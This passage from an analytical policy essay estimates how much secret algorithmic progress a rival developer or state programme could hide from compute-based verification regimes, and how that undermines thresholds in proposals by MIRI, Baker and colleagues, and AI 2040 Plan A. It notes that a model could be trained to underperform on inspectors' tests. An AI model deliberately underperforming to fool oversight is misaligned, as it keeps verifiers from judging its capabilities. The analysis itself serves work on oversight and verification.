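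Allowing for six years of secret gains would raise the multiplier to 729 at g = 3 and to a million at g = 10. This would require assuming that the whole set of methods stays hidden as long as the upper estimate for a single method, which seems too pessimistic to be useful.

### Why rate times time can miss the worst case

The formula M = g^L assumes steady progress, but a rival could have made one very valuable discovery last month.

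A rival could be six months ahead on ordinary methods and also have found a technique worth a tenfold increase in compute, as reasoning training roughly was. At g = 3 the formula gives a multiplier of 1.7, and even the cautious rate gives only 3.2, but the true figure could be 17.

Using g = 10 instead of 3 raises the multiplier by a factor of (10/3)^L. That allows for a 1.8-fold jump if the lead is six months, 3.3-fold at one year, 6.1-fold at 18 months and 37-fold at three years. The cautious rate therefore covers a tenfold jump only if the lead is about 1.9 years or more, so it protects much better against a surprise from a state programme than against one from a company.

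A clearer approach is to keep the central rate and multiply by a separate factor B for one breakthrough:

M = g^L × B

The history of language models suggests several sizes for B. The table applies each one to the three allowances at g = 3.

| Past advance used as a guide | B | Company that releases (L = 1) | Company that holds back (L = 1.5) | Closed state programme (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
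| None | 1 | 3 | 5.2 | 27 |
| GPT-4's mixture-of-experts design | 3 | 9 | 16 | 81 |
| Transformer, lowest central estimate | 7.2 | 22 | 37 | 194 |
| Reasoning training | 10 | 30 | 52 | 270 |
| Transformer at 2017 budgets | 77 | 231 | 400 | 2,079 |
| Transformer at 2023 budgets | 352 | 1,056 | 1,829 | 9,504 |

The Transformer appears three times because its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. If that trend continued to 10^25 FLOP, the advantage would be more than 4,000-fold. This extrapolation goes far beyond any experiment, but it shows that the largest jump in the record is not a safe maximum. A new design whose advantage over the Transformer grew as steeply with compute would most benefit a developer that already had a lot of compute.

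Several of the products in the table are probably too high, because multiplying the separate gains from improvements usually overstates their combined effect. The central rate of 3 already includes past jumps, so including B counts some of them twice. Patel and Han's rate of 1.57 a year comes from a period after the Transformer's invention and leaves out reasoning training. At that rate, three years and a tenfold jump give a multiplier of 39 instead of 270.

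A factor of 10, roughly the size of the most recent large jump, is a sensible default, with 77 as a stress test. A 77-fold jump would require the Transformer to be as far from the best design as the LSTM was in 2017. Nobody can rule that out, but years of work on alternatives have produced nothing comparable in public.

Large algorithmic breakthroughs seem to come once or twice a decade. If a closed programme would make a quarter of them, which is a guess, there is a 7% to 14% chance that it made at least one in the last three years. For a company with a one-year lead and the same share, the chance is 2% to 5%. These chances are high enough that a worst case should include a secret breakthrough, though it is too unlikely to include in a forecast.

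An analyst who needs one multiplier for each case could calculate both 3^L × 10 and 10^L and take the larger. The multiplier would be 30 for a company that releases its models, 52 for one that holds them back and 1,000 for a closed state programme. For the rival that declares 10^25 FLOP, the bounds would be 3 × 10^26, 5.2 × 10^26 and 10^28. Combining the cautious rate with a separate jump would count the same risk twice and raise the state programme's multiplier to 10,000.

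### Is there a ceiling on hidden efficiency?

A ceiling on how efficient methods can become would cap the bound whatever the value of L, but published estimates put it much too far above today's methods to help. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forecast of what happens once AI takes over AI research, estimates that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after that point, so at least as much room must remain today. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the ceiling on effective compute would then be at least 10^31 FLOP. Even at g = 10, a developer would need six years to improve its methods that much.

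The estimate is rough because it rests on guesses. Its author interviewed various people, asking them to guess how far efficiency could exceed the human brain's, and had others review the results. In the discussion under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the author calls the estimated limits "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should be much wider. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect the limit to be far off. It points out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, so much more data-efficient algorithms should be possible.

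Progress could slow long before a physical limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* lists diminishing returns and regulation among the possible causes. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025), who doubt that AI-driven improvement in software could sustain itself for more than one order of magnitude. If they are right, further progress might become much harder for a programme with a fixed stock of chips after a tenfold gain, and the multiplier of 1,000 would be far too high. But their argument is about how long a rapid acceleration could last, and it does not show that better methods run out.

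An analyst therefore can't rely on a ceiling on algorithmic progress to limit the bound. Over the next few years, the pace of the rival's research constrains its lead much more than the amount left to discover does.

### What verification proposals assume

Three detailed proposals for limiting or verifying AI development discuss algorithmic progress, but none gives a number for how much one party might make in secret.

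The draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes closest. MIRI is a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. The drafters write that the upper limit leaves "a buffer against algorithmic progress" but do not say how large the buffer is. Their example of a model near the state of the art in August 2025 is DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The upper limit is about a third of that, so the buffer is threefold, or one year of progress at g = 3. Scher has separately put the yearly gain at 20-fold, which would use up the buffer in less than five months.

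If a closed programme had a 27-fold multiplier, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with public methods, nine times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The multiplier would also weaken the draft's rule on small clusters, which would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities because those chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. With the multiplier, they could match a model trained on 10^24 FLOP with public methods in about 27 days.

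The proposals also differ on whether thresholds should fall over time. MIRI's draft has no schedule for lowering them. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. A government with a secret lead could therefore block a reduction made necessary by its own progress.

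Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of computing power over time, or monitor a great deal from the start. They calculate that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. They want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take over 100 times as long. They do not reduce that margin to account for secret methods, but a 27-fold efficiency gain from such methods would shrink a hundredfold delay to less than fourfold.

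Baker and colleagues take almost the opposite approach. They think it is probably impossible to keep a fixed capability out of reach forever, so they would use verification to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences. They define large-scale computing as thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and they expect this definition to track the leading developers, so their threshold would tend to rise. One thousand H100s at 40% of their rated speed perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. A rival with a 27-fold multiplier could turn that into roughly 8 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, more than Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, with no more chips than the bottom of the monitored range.

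Only MIRI's draft makes restrictions on algorithmic research a central requirement. It would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Larger approved runs could use only techniques from an official list, and inspectors would check the training code. An unfamiliar method in that code would be evidence of forbidden research. The drafters justify the ban partly by the risk of a sudden jump, citing the 7.2-fold estimate for the Transformer. They admit that a small project using ordinary hardware might escape notice.

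Baker and colleagues mention rules on algorithm experiments that need a lot of compute as one way to gain time, though one with significant drawbacks. Such rules would miss the many discoveries that need only small experiments. Scher and Thiergart work through the goals of locating chips, ruling out large training runs and checking that model evaluations are authentic, but not the goal of restricting research.

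Plan A, a newer proposal from the non-profit AI Futures Project, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). It would reduce secret leads by requiring leading companies to make their algorithms public (*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). If the companies complied fully, their methods would join the public baseline and L would fall to about zero for every declared developer. The bound would then have to cover only covert projects.

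The plan's supporters think those projects would fall behind. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the proposal, write that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* ranks covert projects as a smaller risk than a breakdown of the deal. But a covert project could use everything the declared companies published, so any discovery of its own would put it ahead in methods, though it would lack the compute to make full use of that lead.

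In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter notes that the plan largely discounts the possibility that a small laboratory will find an approach that needs little compute. The commenter mostly agrees, because about 90% of past algorithmic progress depended on scale. This offers some reassurance about small laboratories but not about a rival with 10^25 FLOP, because methods that depend on scale would help it most.

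### Observations that would change the allowance

How long a programme has been secret limits how far ahead it can be. If it stopped publishing and releasing models a year ago, and it makes discoveries no faster than the public field, its lead is at most one year plus any lead it already had. For a new programme built from companies that were at the frontier, an analyst could start by assuming a lead of one year (L = 1) and raise the figure each year, up to three. Assuming three years from the start would burden honest parties unnecessarily.

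We can measure part of the rival's lead from its released models instead of assuming it. Suppose inspectors confirm that the rival trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, and experts estimate that public methods would have needed 4 × 10^25 to match it. Then the rival's multiplier was 4 when it trained that model, and L has to cover only what it has discovered since. The measurement is imperfect because the rival may have distilled from another country's model, which would make its methods look better than they are. It may also have kept a stronger model for itself.

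Inspections could provide similar evidence without a public release. Baker and colleagues describe secure computing clusters on which a verifying state could test a rival's model and learn only the results, not its code or parameters. A high score from a model with little declared compute would show that the rival had an efficient method, even if the inspectors never learned what it was. A low score would be less informative, because the rival could have trained the model to underperform.

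A rival's published papers justify assuming fewer years of secret gains if they come from its leading researchers and describe methods that work in large training runs. Frequent minor papers do not, since a programme could publish those and withhold its important work. The most useful papers reveal when a method first worked. If the rival regularly publishes important methods within six months of first getting them to work, an allowance of three years is hard to defend.

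When researchers stop publishing, the analyst should consider assuming more years of secret gains. There are few enough important researchers to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to developing the most advanced models. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists only 199 authors. If several dozen such researchers disappeared from conferences and author lists within a few months, outsiders could notice.

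Silence alone is weak evidence, because companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons, as Google DeepMind did with its embargo on strategic papers. It would be stronger evidence if the same researchers also lost permission to travel or moved to a single guarded site. Interviews could help, and both MIRI's draft and Baker and colleagues include them, though Baker and colleagues warn that the value of interviews depends on how well participants can lie.

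An analyst should revise B when a discovery becomes public. After DeepSeek published its recipe for reasoning training in January 2025, the method was no longer a secret advantage for any developer, although a developer could still have a better version. The analyst should also check whether the rival's earlier results make more sense if it already had the newly public method.

The strongest reason for a larger allowance would be signs that the rival had fully automated its AI research. The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that AI systems would then make at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that they would make at least ten years of progress in that time. It counts a year of progress as a tenfold increase in effective compute, so three years would mean a 1,000-fold gain. Such a rival could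 therefore use up the entire cautious allowance for a closed state programme between two annual inspections.
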